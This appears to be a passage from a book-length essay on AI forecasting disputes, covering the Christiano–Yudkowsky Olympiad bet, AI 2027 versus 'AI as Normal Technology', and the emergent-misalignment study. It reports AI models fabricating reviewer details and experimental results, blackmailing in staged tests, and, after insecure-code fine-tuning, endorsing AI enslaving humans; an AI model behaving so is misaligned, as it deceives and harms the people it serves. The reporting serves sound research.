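Someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally beforehand would give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight if an AI won a gold medal, and Christiano about 52 percent if none did.

The question was unlikely to settle much. If Yudkowsky's 16 percent was exactly right, he would gain only 0.05 bits of evidence on average, because he would usually lose an eighth of a bit. An observer who trusted both men equally would need about 4.2 bits to become 95 percent confident in Yudkowsky. That would take five straight wins on questions like this one, or about 85 such questions on average. Christiano acknowledged that such updates are slow and wished the two had more bets.

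A commenter thought that even one bit of evidence was far too much. Neither man had put much effort into his forecast, so the commenter suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 1.05 after a gold medal, or Christiano's by 1.005 after none. Christiano largely agreed and moved his claim about doubling to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. The concession seems correct. The factor of 2 is a proper measure of how well the two forecasts did, but we would need a further argument to show that the forecasts came from the two men's theories of takeoff.

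### What Christiano said each outcome would mean

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) by 2040 would rise from 25 percent to perhaps 40 percent. His probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30 to 50 percent, since he would take a medal as evidence that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the steady growth of models does. He would also suspect that he had been overconfident about the future in general.

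These numbers imply that he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it was not. They also imply that if no AI won gold, his probability of a hard takeoff would fall only from 30 percent to about 28 percent.

He then listed limits on what the result would show. He had never worked in automated theorem proving, so the question mostly tested one of his intuitions about it. Few people had invested in the field, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in areas where many people compete. There was also hardly any trend to extrapolate. These limits seem to be in tension with a 20-point jump in his probability of a hard takeoff. The two are compatible if a surprise in one neglected field makes surprises elsewhere more likely, but he did not state this explicitly.

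Christiano made two further commitments that mattered later. He said that a silver medal would not change his view, and that a gold medal won without solving the hardest problem would move him in the same direction as any other gold, but less far. The post doesn't list similar commitments from Yudkowsky, so nobody could say in advance what he would give up if no AI won gold.

### Gold without the hardest problem

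In July 2024 Google's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for silver, though they took days and contestants get only two sessions of four and a half hours. Traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* then argued over what the two men had meant, and whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems months late. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano had required an AI built before the Olympiad it entered. Christiano told the traders he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

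Shortly before that contest he posted detailed terms. The AI had to earn gold without partial credit, inside the contestants' time limit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems or report the best of a hundred full attempts. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Under the looser deadline he would probably have said 10 percent instead of 8, which would have cut Yudkowsky's gain from 1 bit to about 0.7.

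Christiano thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task he knew well (he had been at the Olympiad in 2008), and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he disagreed with most. He also attributed part of the error to public progress in AI mathematics, which since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems, for 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model had the same score and had also failed on the sixth problem. Three former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company, while the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's. Manifold's market resolved to yes on December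 9, and Christiano confirmed the result.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) describes the outcome as not entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem and none did. That is too generous to him, since he had agreed in 2022 to count such a gold medal as a win for Yudkowsky. His 4 percent forecast was also consistent with the result, but it earned him no credit relative to Yudkowsky, who had not given a competing number. Neither man appears to have given revised probabilities since the result, so it is unclear how much of the planned update Christiano made.

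### How much the medals revealed about AI

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest happened to be a poor test. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by both AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
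| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An Olympiad usually has two hard problems. This one had one very hard problem and five easy or medium ones, which had happened only once before since 2000. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 on Chen's scale the year before, and Google had reported in May that a version of Gemini had solved one rated 30 from the US national contest. The medals therefore placed AI between 25 and 50 on the scale, where earlier results had already placed it. Epoch AI does see progress in reliability, because each model submitted one proof per problem and its proofs of the five easier problems had no logical gaps.

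Before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) called medals "a fickle metric", because the cutoff depends on how human contestants do and AI systems struggle with different things than humans. It gave AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of gold, nearly all of it from scenarios in which the program solved problems laboriously, without any new ability. It gave only a 5 percent chance that a general language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution to any problem. Two models then solved problem 3. Epoch AI explains this by saying that problem 3 was unusually easy. Chen's ratings support that explanation, though Epoch AI arrived at it after the result.

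How much people learned from the medals also depends on what they already knew. When Christiano published his forecast, OpenAI had just built a program that could solve two Olympiad problems. The forecast covered all three years of progress from that program to the gold medals, so someone who had followed every step would have learned much less in July 2025 than someone who knew only about the earlier program. Even so, the medals surprised many people who were watching. In the comments on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), one reader wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen", and another pointed out that Manifold's traders had given it about a 40 percent chance just before the announcement.

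### What happened to the original dispute

After the result, a commenter on Christiano's post wrote of having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were." The commenter suggested that one reason was that people had confused slow timelines with smooth takeoff, because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

This diagnosis seems right, because an early gold medal is evidence about how fast AI is improving, and fast progress can be smooth. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, described AI mastering a series of tests on which top humans need about 0.1, 1, 10 and then 100 minutes per problem. Google's score had risen from 28 points to 35 in a year. A gradualist with short timelines would have expected roughly this pattern. Yudkowsky won on the date, but AI's progress up to that point looks, if anything, more like the gradual improvement Christiano expected.

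That is also limited evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky expects the break to come at around human-level ability in general, and an exam for school students cannot show what happens there. The exam also doesn't measure the world economy, which Christiano had used to define takeoff. One reader who later reviewed the 2021 exchange thought Christiano had done slightly better overall, because he had predicted more investment and revenue before human-level AI and a smoother rise in coding ability. But that reader also found the two hard to compare, since Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

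The result was therefore not decisive in the sense used earlier. Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed, eventually in great detail, on what would count as a gold medal, but never on how much more likely one would be if takeoff were going to be sudden.

### Problems with bets

Another weakness of betting about AI is that a person who bets on the end of the world cannot collect. To get around this, Caplan (2017), an economist who considers Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

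This solves the problem of collecting, but it makes the odds hard to interpret because the bet is also a loan. Doubling money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation. If Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2030 the same as a dollar in 2017, he breaks even if the chance of doom is 50 percent. If he discounts the future at 3 percent a year, he breaks even at about 27 percent. At 5.5 percent a year, he would accept the terms even if he had no fear of AI. Long bets on prediction markets have a related problem. One trader thought the early price of the Olympiad market was far too high but noted that betting against it would lock up money for years.

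Losing a bet may also leave the loser's main position intact. Barnett and Besiroglu, two of the optimists whose essay on "stories of doom" came up at the beginning, once bet that AI would progress slowly. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one event on a list happened by the end of 2025. The list included a robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes, and a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Using a list makes the result depend less on luck with any single item. Barnett later wrote that they would very probably lose. Both remained optimistic about the danger, which is consistent because their case rests more on how controllable AI is and on gradual progress than on AI arriving late.

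### A bet with careful terms

The Olympiad forecasts needed three years of clarification, whereas the parties to an August 2026 bet on economic growth settled their main terms within about two days, in public posts on X. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen $25,000 each on explosive growth in the United States by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 against it. At these odds of 4 to 1, the bet is attractive to the first side if they think explosive growth is more than 20 percent likely, and to the second if they think it is less likely than that.

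The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, defined as the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Moll and MacAskill each posted a clause to close a loophole that could hurt his own side. Moll's clause requires the comparison with the previous peak, so that a rebound after a recession doesn't count as fast growth. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and recovered to 98 a year later, it would have grown by 15.3 percent but would still be below the old peak. MacAskill's clause counts only humans as population, because output per person would be lower if official statistics someday included AI systems.

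The terms also specify the official data series and which estimate to use if growth is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent. Later revisions of the data cannot reopen the bet. The parties adjust all payments for inflation and settle as soon as a qualifying quarter appears, so a winner does not have to wait until 2034.

Nobody has put money in escrow, and the parties will choose an arbiter only if a dispute arises. The odds also do not translate exactly into a probability, because $100,000 may be worth less to a winner after explosive economic growth. That would make the bet less appealing to the fast-growth side, so MacAskill and the others may think the chance is well above 20 percent. Nobody had to state a probability, so an observer will not be able to score the two sides in bits as Christiano did.

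The answer to Moll and MacAskill's precise question about growth will show which of them was right, but it will not settle whether AI is dangerous. The participants in the 2023 project disagreed about whether such growth would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

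## Why AI risk optimists and pessimists predict much the same near future

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. Larsen had helped write a widely read scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than humans within a few years. Kapoor had co-written the best-known case that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, later brought in more people from both camps.

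The search for near-term disagreements failed, which surprised all three of them. That November, the two camps described the result in a joint essay for the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They still disagreed "wildly" about the distant future, but they mostly expected the same things over the next few years.

### The two positions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In its scenario, AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Better AI systems then speed up the building of still better ones, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The scenario has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race ahead. The title caused some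 confusion because the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later, since they also thought AGI could take much longer.

Less than two weeks afterward, Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, who work at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In their newsletter of the same name, they explain that a new technology reaches society in stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Better models do little to speed up the later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on equipment from the middle of the 20th century, although the harm from the delay is well known. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI without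 first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That makes them optimists in the sense used here, though they object to the label "AI skeptic".

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's team replied that the main disagreement was over recursive self-improvement, which they expected to begin within 2 to 10 years. They argued that slow adoption by hospitals or courts would not delay it, because AI companies are the first to use their own models and face little regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the automation of AI research would increase gradually. The team agreed, but replied that even a steep increase looks gradual when viewed in small enough steps.

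### What both camps expected by 2029

Everyone involved in the joint essay defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI. They expected AI to speed up AI research before then, but not dramatically, because the parts it cannot do will hold up the rest, and they did not expect it to be able to work alone for long periods. They also agreed that if companies did build and deploy strong AGI within ten years, the consequences would not be normal at all.

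Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet neither side would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although Kokotajlo's team only just agreed. They expected that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with companies still employing humans for most work and AI unable to discover new science independently.

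The table shows what they still disagreed about.

| Question | Kokotajlo's team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What would produce strong AGI? | Automated AI research inside companies | A feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace |
| When might it arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, with no date given |
| When will AI stop failing at simple tasks? | Probably within 10 years | Probably much later |
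| How long will humans be better at many jobs? | Until strong AGI | At least 50 years |
| Can people manage AI without solving alignment? | Only while it is weaker | Other controls will help manage its effects |

Several of the shared forecasts are almost impossible to get wrong. For example, both camps said they would not be surprised if AI could not book flights reliably in 2029, which is consistent with either outcome. Someone who gives failure a 30 percent chance and someone who gives it 80 percent could both agree with that statement. That gap would be a real near-term disagreement, but the joint essay gives no probabilities for such questions, so the camps may have agreed less than they thought. The workshop also included only Carlini and one person from each team, and two days of discussion among three people is weak evidence that no other question would divide the camps more clearly.

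### Where events have overtaken both camps

Some of the joint forecasts look sound a year later. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., April 2026) reported that AI models had started to saturate most major benchmarks. They are still unreliable at everyday tasks. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks set among ordinary office files such as emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts. On average, even agents running on the leading models failed to complete four out of ten in full. Companies already offer agents that shop and book for their users, so whether the forecast holds now depends on how often such agents make mistakes.

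An experiment by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues shows the kind of error the joint essay describes. An AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published through Apple's review process, which involves filling in many forms. But it forgot where it had stored the correct login details, and it invented a phone number for the reviewers. A human assistant who could do the rest of the job probably wouldn't make up a phone number.

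Other forecasts now look wrong. The camps had agreed that AI would not work alone for long periods before strong AGI arrived. Two months later, as Kapoor and colleagues recount, Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. The browser was far from ready for the public, but the agents had worked on it for a week without interruption.

The camps had also agreed that AI would not dramatically accelerate AI research before strong AGI. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance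 of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. METR's own range ran from 1.3 to 3 times, and a value near the bottom would be much less surprising. But if the central estimate is right, the pessimists had underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, which is central to their theory.

The forecast about new science is harder to judge because the joint essay doesn't define "independently". A proof that AI finds at a mathematician's request would count under a loose reading, but not under a strict one that excludes any result for which people chose the problem and steered the work.

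In the natural sciences, agents still fall well short of human researchers. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a test in which scientists at US national laboratories suggested unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine leading agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Readers can check a proof line by line, but they may not notice an invented experiment unless they inspect the agent's logs.

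One camp has largely abandoned the forecast that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Agreement between opponents was therefore a poor guarantee of accuracy. Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, and AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd says his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

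### How the scenario scored

Kokotajlo's team has graded its own predictions, which few people in this debate do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), they estimated the actual pace of progress on each quantity relative to the scenario. On average, progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent using data up to July 2026. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

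Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on a test of fixing software bugs rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5 percent, so the gain was about a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 104 percent of the pace the team intended to predict, but only 66 percent of the pace in its published graph, because the graph contained an error.

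The grade depends on the averaging method. The mean over categories gives figures around 60 percent, while the median over individual predictions gives 84 percent. The graders also wrote the scenario, but outsiders can check at least some of the judgments using an independent project, the *AI 2027 Tracker*. It gives each prediction its own page, with evidence for and against it and a note on what would change its status.

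Neither grading tests the part of the scenario that people argue about. The scenario's predictions for 2025 concerned benchmarks, revenue and clumsy shopping agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor had no strong reason to dispute any of them. A perfect score would have shown that the team understood the trends, but it would have been little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion follows, and even less about whether people would survive one.

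### The metrics they promised

At the end of the joint essay, the two camps said they were working together on metrics to show which future was coming. No joint metrics seem to have appeared since. Each side has built its own metrics, but both now focus on whether AI can do AI research.

Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 others started CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy tasks in the real world and studies the logs. Its members have a range of expectations about AI, but none are from Kokotajlo's team. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' human authors then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

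The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the human researchers but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticized the papers, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also stopped with more than half the budget unspent.

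Two papers are a small sample, and the newest models may do better. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. But Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found something similar with a numerical measure. They asked recent models to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently invented and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains.

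In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's team favored a different kind of measure, coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolated its growth to the point where AI could replace those engineers altogether. Coding uplift measures how much people achieve with AI's help, whereas CRUX tests AI working alone. Both could be accurate about the present, because agents that handle all the engineering might double a company's pace and still be unable to identify which experiments are worth running.

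The two camps published statements on the same day, November 10, 2026. Lifland and colleagues called for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier development. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization to study how institutions can adapt. Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. The first item on their research agenda is measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement, and they plan to repeat the CRUX tests regularly.

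Narayanan's position has moved somewhat toward a shared crux. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that recursive self-improvement was not a crux for them, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) described their framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement made the future unlike the past.

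The pessimists' new forecasts also give the camps a near-term disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor have not given a probability that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028, but suppose they put it at 5 percent. Compared with a pessimist at 65 percent, the evidence would favor the pessimist by a factor of 13 if it happened and the optimists by a factor of 2.7 if it didn't. For a pessimist at 35 percent, the factors would be 7 and about 1.5. That would be far more evidence than Christiano and Yudkowsky could get from their bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, and they failed to find a second bet.

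### Why the predictions overlap

The simplest reason is that the two sides disagree about what happens beyond a threshold that AI has not yet crossed. Kokotajlo expects research to accelerate dramatically once AI can do all of it, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks in the world to keep limiting progress. Before that threshold, both sides predict useful AI that gradually improves.

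Waiting for the threshold produces evidence very slowly. Suppose a pessimist thinks that an intelligence explosion has a 10 percent chance of starting in any given year if it hasn't started already, and an optimist thinks the chance is close to zero. A year without one favors the optimist by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Reaching a factor of 20 would take 29 such years. If the explosion does start, the evidence arrives all at once, possibly too late to act on. Lifland expects that careful observers will find evidence that distinguishes the two views before strong AGI, but worries that many people will not update on it because it may not be conclusive.

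Until then, both camps extend the same trend lines. Much of the discussion of AI progress relies on METR's time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human needs) that a model can complete at a given success rate, and anyone predicting next year's figure will start by extending that curve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey designed to track something like the *AI 2027* worldview. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the respondents expected a score of 88 percent on the software-bug test by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Those errors are informative about forecasters in general, but a question about next year's score will rarely distinguish optimists from pessimists if both extend the same trend.

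Optimists and pessimists disagree more about what METR's trend in time horizons means. Lifland and colleagues admit that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to automate a software engineer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, so on a simple extrapolation that change alone brings the date of automation forward by about six months. Someone less impressed by the model could accept all of METR's measurements and keep the old date.

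The two camps also disagree about how AI is being used today. Kokotajlo's team cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions as evidence of rapid adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The surveys evidently measured different things, and each camp has a reason to prefer its own. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence on adoption comes out. If the camps can't agree on how doctors use AI now, a joint prediction about how doctors will use it in 2028 would need very careful resolution criteria.

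Both views also fit a wide range of results. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the idea of AI as a normal technology surged. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the new supporters had misunderstood it. Their framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should count as evidence for or against it. Their reasoning is right, but it means that nearly all news about AI models is useless as a test of the framework.

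Such news is worse for Kokotajlo's team, though a surprise usually changes the team's dates and not its theory. In the seven months before the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. Since then their forecasts have moved back toward 2027. Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but one slow year will not refute a theory whose date can move in both directions.

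The camps also disagree about which questions matter. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the cruxes identified by Scott Alexander, of the *AI 2027* team, were quite different from their own. They dislike being asked to describe 2035 or 2045, an exercise they consider meaningful only within their opponents' worldview. The blog post *On different worldviews*, by a writer who leans toward the normal-technology side, likewise concludes that the camps differ less in their concrete predictions than in what they treat as central. This fits the 2023 project, in which even the best shared crux was expected to narrow the gap by only about a percentage point.

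Incentives probably make the problem worse, because precise predictions can embarrass their authors in a way that vague ones almost never do. Kokotajlo's team put a year in the title of their scenario and has had to explain ever since that it was not their median. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had been more precise and included intermediate steps. People do sometimes admit their mistakes voluntarily. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked the case for short timelines, but its writer later added "It looks like I was wrong!" at the top.

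Before the joint essay was written, Narayanan and Kapoor had said that common ground on policy mattered more to them than agreement in beliefs. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others edited it until it represented everyone's views. This process works well for producing a statement that legislators can use, but it tends to remove the specific claims that a test would need.

### Whether the case for doom can be tested

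Critics treat the lack of early predictions as a fault in the pessimists' theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, whose essay title refers to "unfalsifiable stories of doom", argue that if every result up to the catastrophe fits the theory, those results cannot support it.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. Calling this unfalsifiable is too strong, because one superintelligence built that way, with people still alive long afterward, would refute it, but they want nobody to run that experiment. A fairer complaint is that the claim gives little indication of what we should see before then. Pessimists should accept that where the claim makes no early predictions, early results can't support it.

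If pessimists count blackmail in a staged test as evidence for their theory, they must also count good behavior as evidence against it. Suppose a pessimist thinks a model has a 90 percent chance of blackmailing someone in the test if training produces alien drives, and a 60 percent chance if it does not. Blackmail then favors the theory by a factor of 1.5, but good behavior counts against it by a factor of 4 (40 percent divided by 10). The pessimist can avoid this by saying that a dangerous model might behave well to escape notice, which is a reasonable worry. But they then have to lower the 90 percent estimate, which makes blackmail weaker evidence too.

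Pessimists reply that one can be surer of a process's outcome than of the steps leading to it. Yudkowsky has long used chess as an example. A beginner playing a far stronger opponent can predict who will lose without being able to predict the moves. In their book, he and Soares similarly distinguish easy predictions about the future from hard ones, and count the fatal outcome as easy.

A forecaster can be worth hearing on the outcome without predicting the path correctly, just as someone can predict that a much stronger chess player will win without predicting the moves. But confidence about chess comes from a record of earlier games, which determines the players' ratings. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent should expect to score about one point in a hundred games. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between humans and superintelligent machines,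 so the chess example doesn't show that the outcome of such a contest is predictable. Confidence about that outcome has to come from the arguments about training and goals, some of which concern things that researchers can examine in today's models, such as whether good behavior in training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

The charge applies much less to Kokotajlo's team. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they deliberately filled the scenario with "concrete, falsifiable predictions", and they have published the results. But the predictions graded so far are mostly about the speed of AI progress, so critics who want an early test of the claim that AI will turn on people still don't have one.

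Pessimists also answer that their opponents' theories are no easier to test, and they have a good case. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. They expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for 50 years, which nobody can confirm for a long time. Barnett and his co-authors also proposed their "human drives" theory after the events it explains.

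One defense of the optimists is that they hold the default view. *On different worldviews* compares the normal-technology position to a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing unusual is happening, which others have to overturn. Many earlier technologies did spread slowly, which gives that assumption some support. But the 2023 project found that the two sides disagree about what the default is, and a null hypothesis still has to be one that some result could reject.

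Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. They replied that their view of human ability was never based on biology, and that extra computation can improve forecasting only a little, unlike chess. Brier scores could settle the forecasting claim fairly directly if the two camps agreed on a deadline, the human team and how large a margin counts as "meaningful". If AI easily beat such teams, that would weaken part of the argument that human abilities are near a practical ceiling, but it would not show that AI is dangerous.

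Neither optimists nor pessimists are consistently more willing to risk being wrong. Kokotajlo's team, which is very worried, has risked the most by publishing dates and numbers that will be easy to check by the end of 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor have risked less, and Yudkowsky and Soares have made few near-term predictions that could prove them wrong.

A claim that cannot be tested in time may still be true, and governments have to decide what to do before anyone knows. The joint essay is more specific about what they should do than about what will happen. All the signatories agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would keep today's AI from controlling critical systems, require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test models both during and after training. All of them, including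 the two who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, also want governments to watch for one that a company keeps secret.

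## AI experiments whose results were forecast in advance

A single experiment can surprise both optimists and pessimists about AI, even though they may expect much the same of the next few years. To know whether it did, researchers have to ask people for their predictions before showing them the results. Two studies from 2025 did this. One found that models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated questions, and the other found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

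### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found the first result by accident. They had fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to write code with security holes, to test whether the models could report doing so. Betley explains in a passage quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment* that the models also rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, so the team checked whether that was true.

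Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. Afterward, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, expressed sympathy for Nazism or said that AI should enslave humans, which they called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained on secure code, or when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore seems to depend more on the apparent intent behind the code than on the code itself.

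How often GPT-4o misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. According to a critical comment on the replication that Ed and Anna describe in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, it misbehaved 20 percent of the time on a few questions the original team had selected, but 5.7 percent of the time on the team's pre-registered questions. A jailbroken GPT-4o, which was trained to accept harmful requests, scored 5.2 percent on the same pre-registered set. Training on secure code had no such effect, so the commenter went too far in doubting that the original study had shown broad misalignment at all. Still, the lower figure is the better starting point for estimating how common the behavior was. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* also uses the 48 pre-registered questions to avoid a biased selection.

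### What researchers had expected

Before releasing the paper, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The researchers judged how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in. Evans reported that they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. His summary does not include the number of respondents.

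Hiding the real results in a list was a sensible precaution, because people who see only one result can guess that it is the true one. But a rating of "highly surprising" is less useful than a probability, because it could mean a 20 percent chance or a 1 percent chance and can't be given a Brier score.

The survey was useful as soon as the paper came out, when a number of people said the result was obvious. One of them told Evans that a model trained to undermine its users would naturally become misaligned more broadly. Evans replied that researchers who had not seen the result did not expect it. The critic accepted this and said the researchers had been wrong. They may have been, but without the survey, people could have assumed that everyone had always shared the critic's view.

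A few people made predictions before the next results arrived. Colin Fraser, a commentator on language models, suggested that the training had reversed what OpenAI had earlier taught GPT-4o about good behavior. He proposed repeating the experiment on a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. If he was right, there would be nothing to reverse, and the effect should not appear. *On Emergent Misalignment* also recorded a forecast by Claude 3.7, which gave the effect an 85 percent chance of appearing in a base model. In the April 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported that it did appear in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences. Fraser's theory therefore failed the test he had proposed within about two months.

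### What causes it

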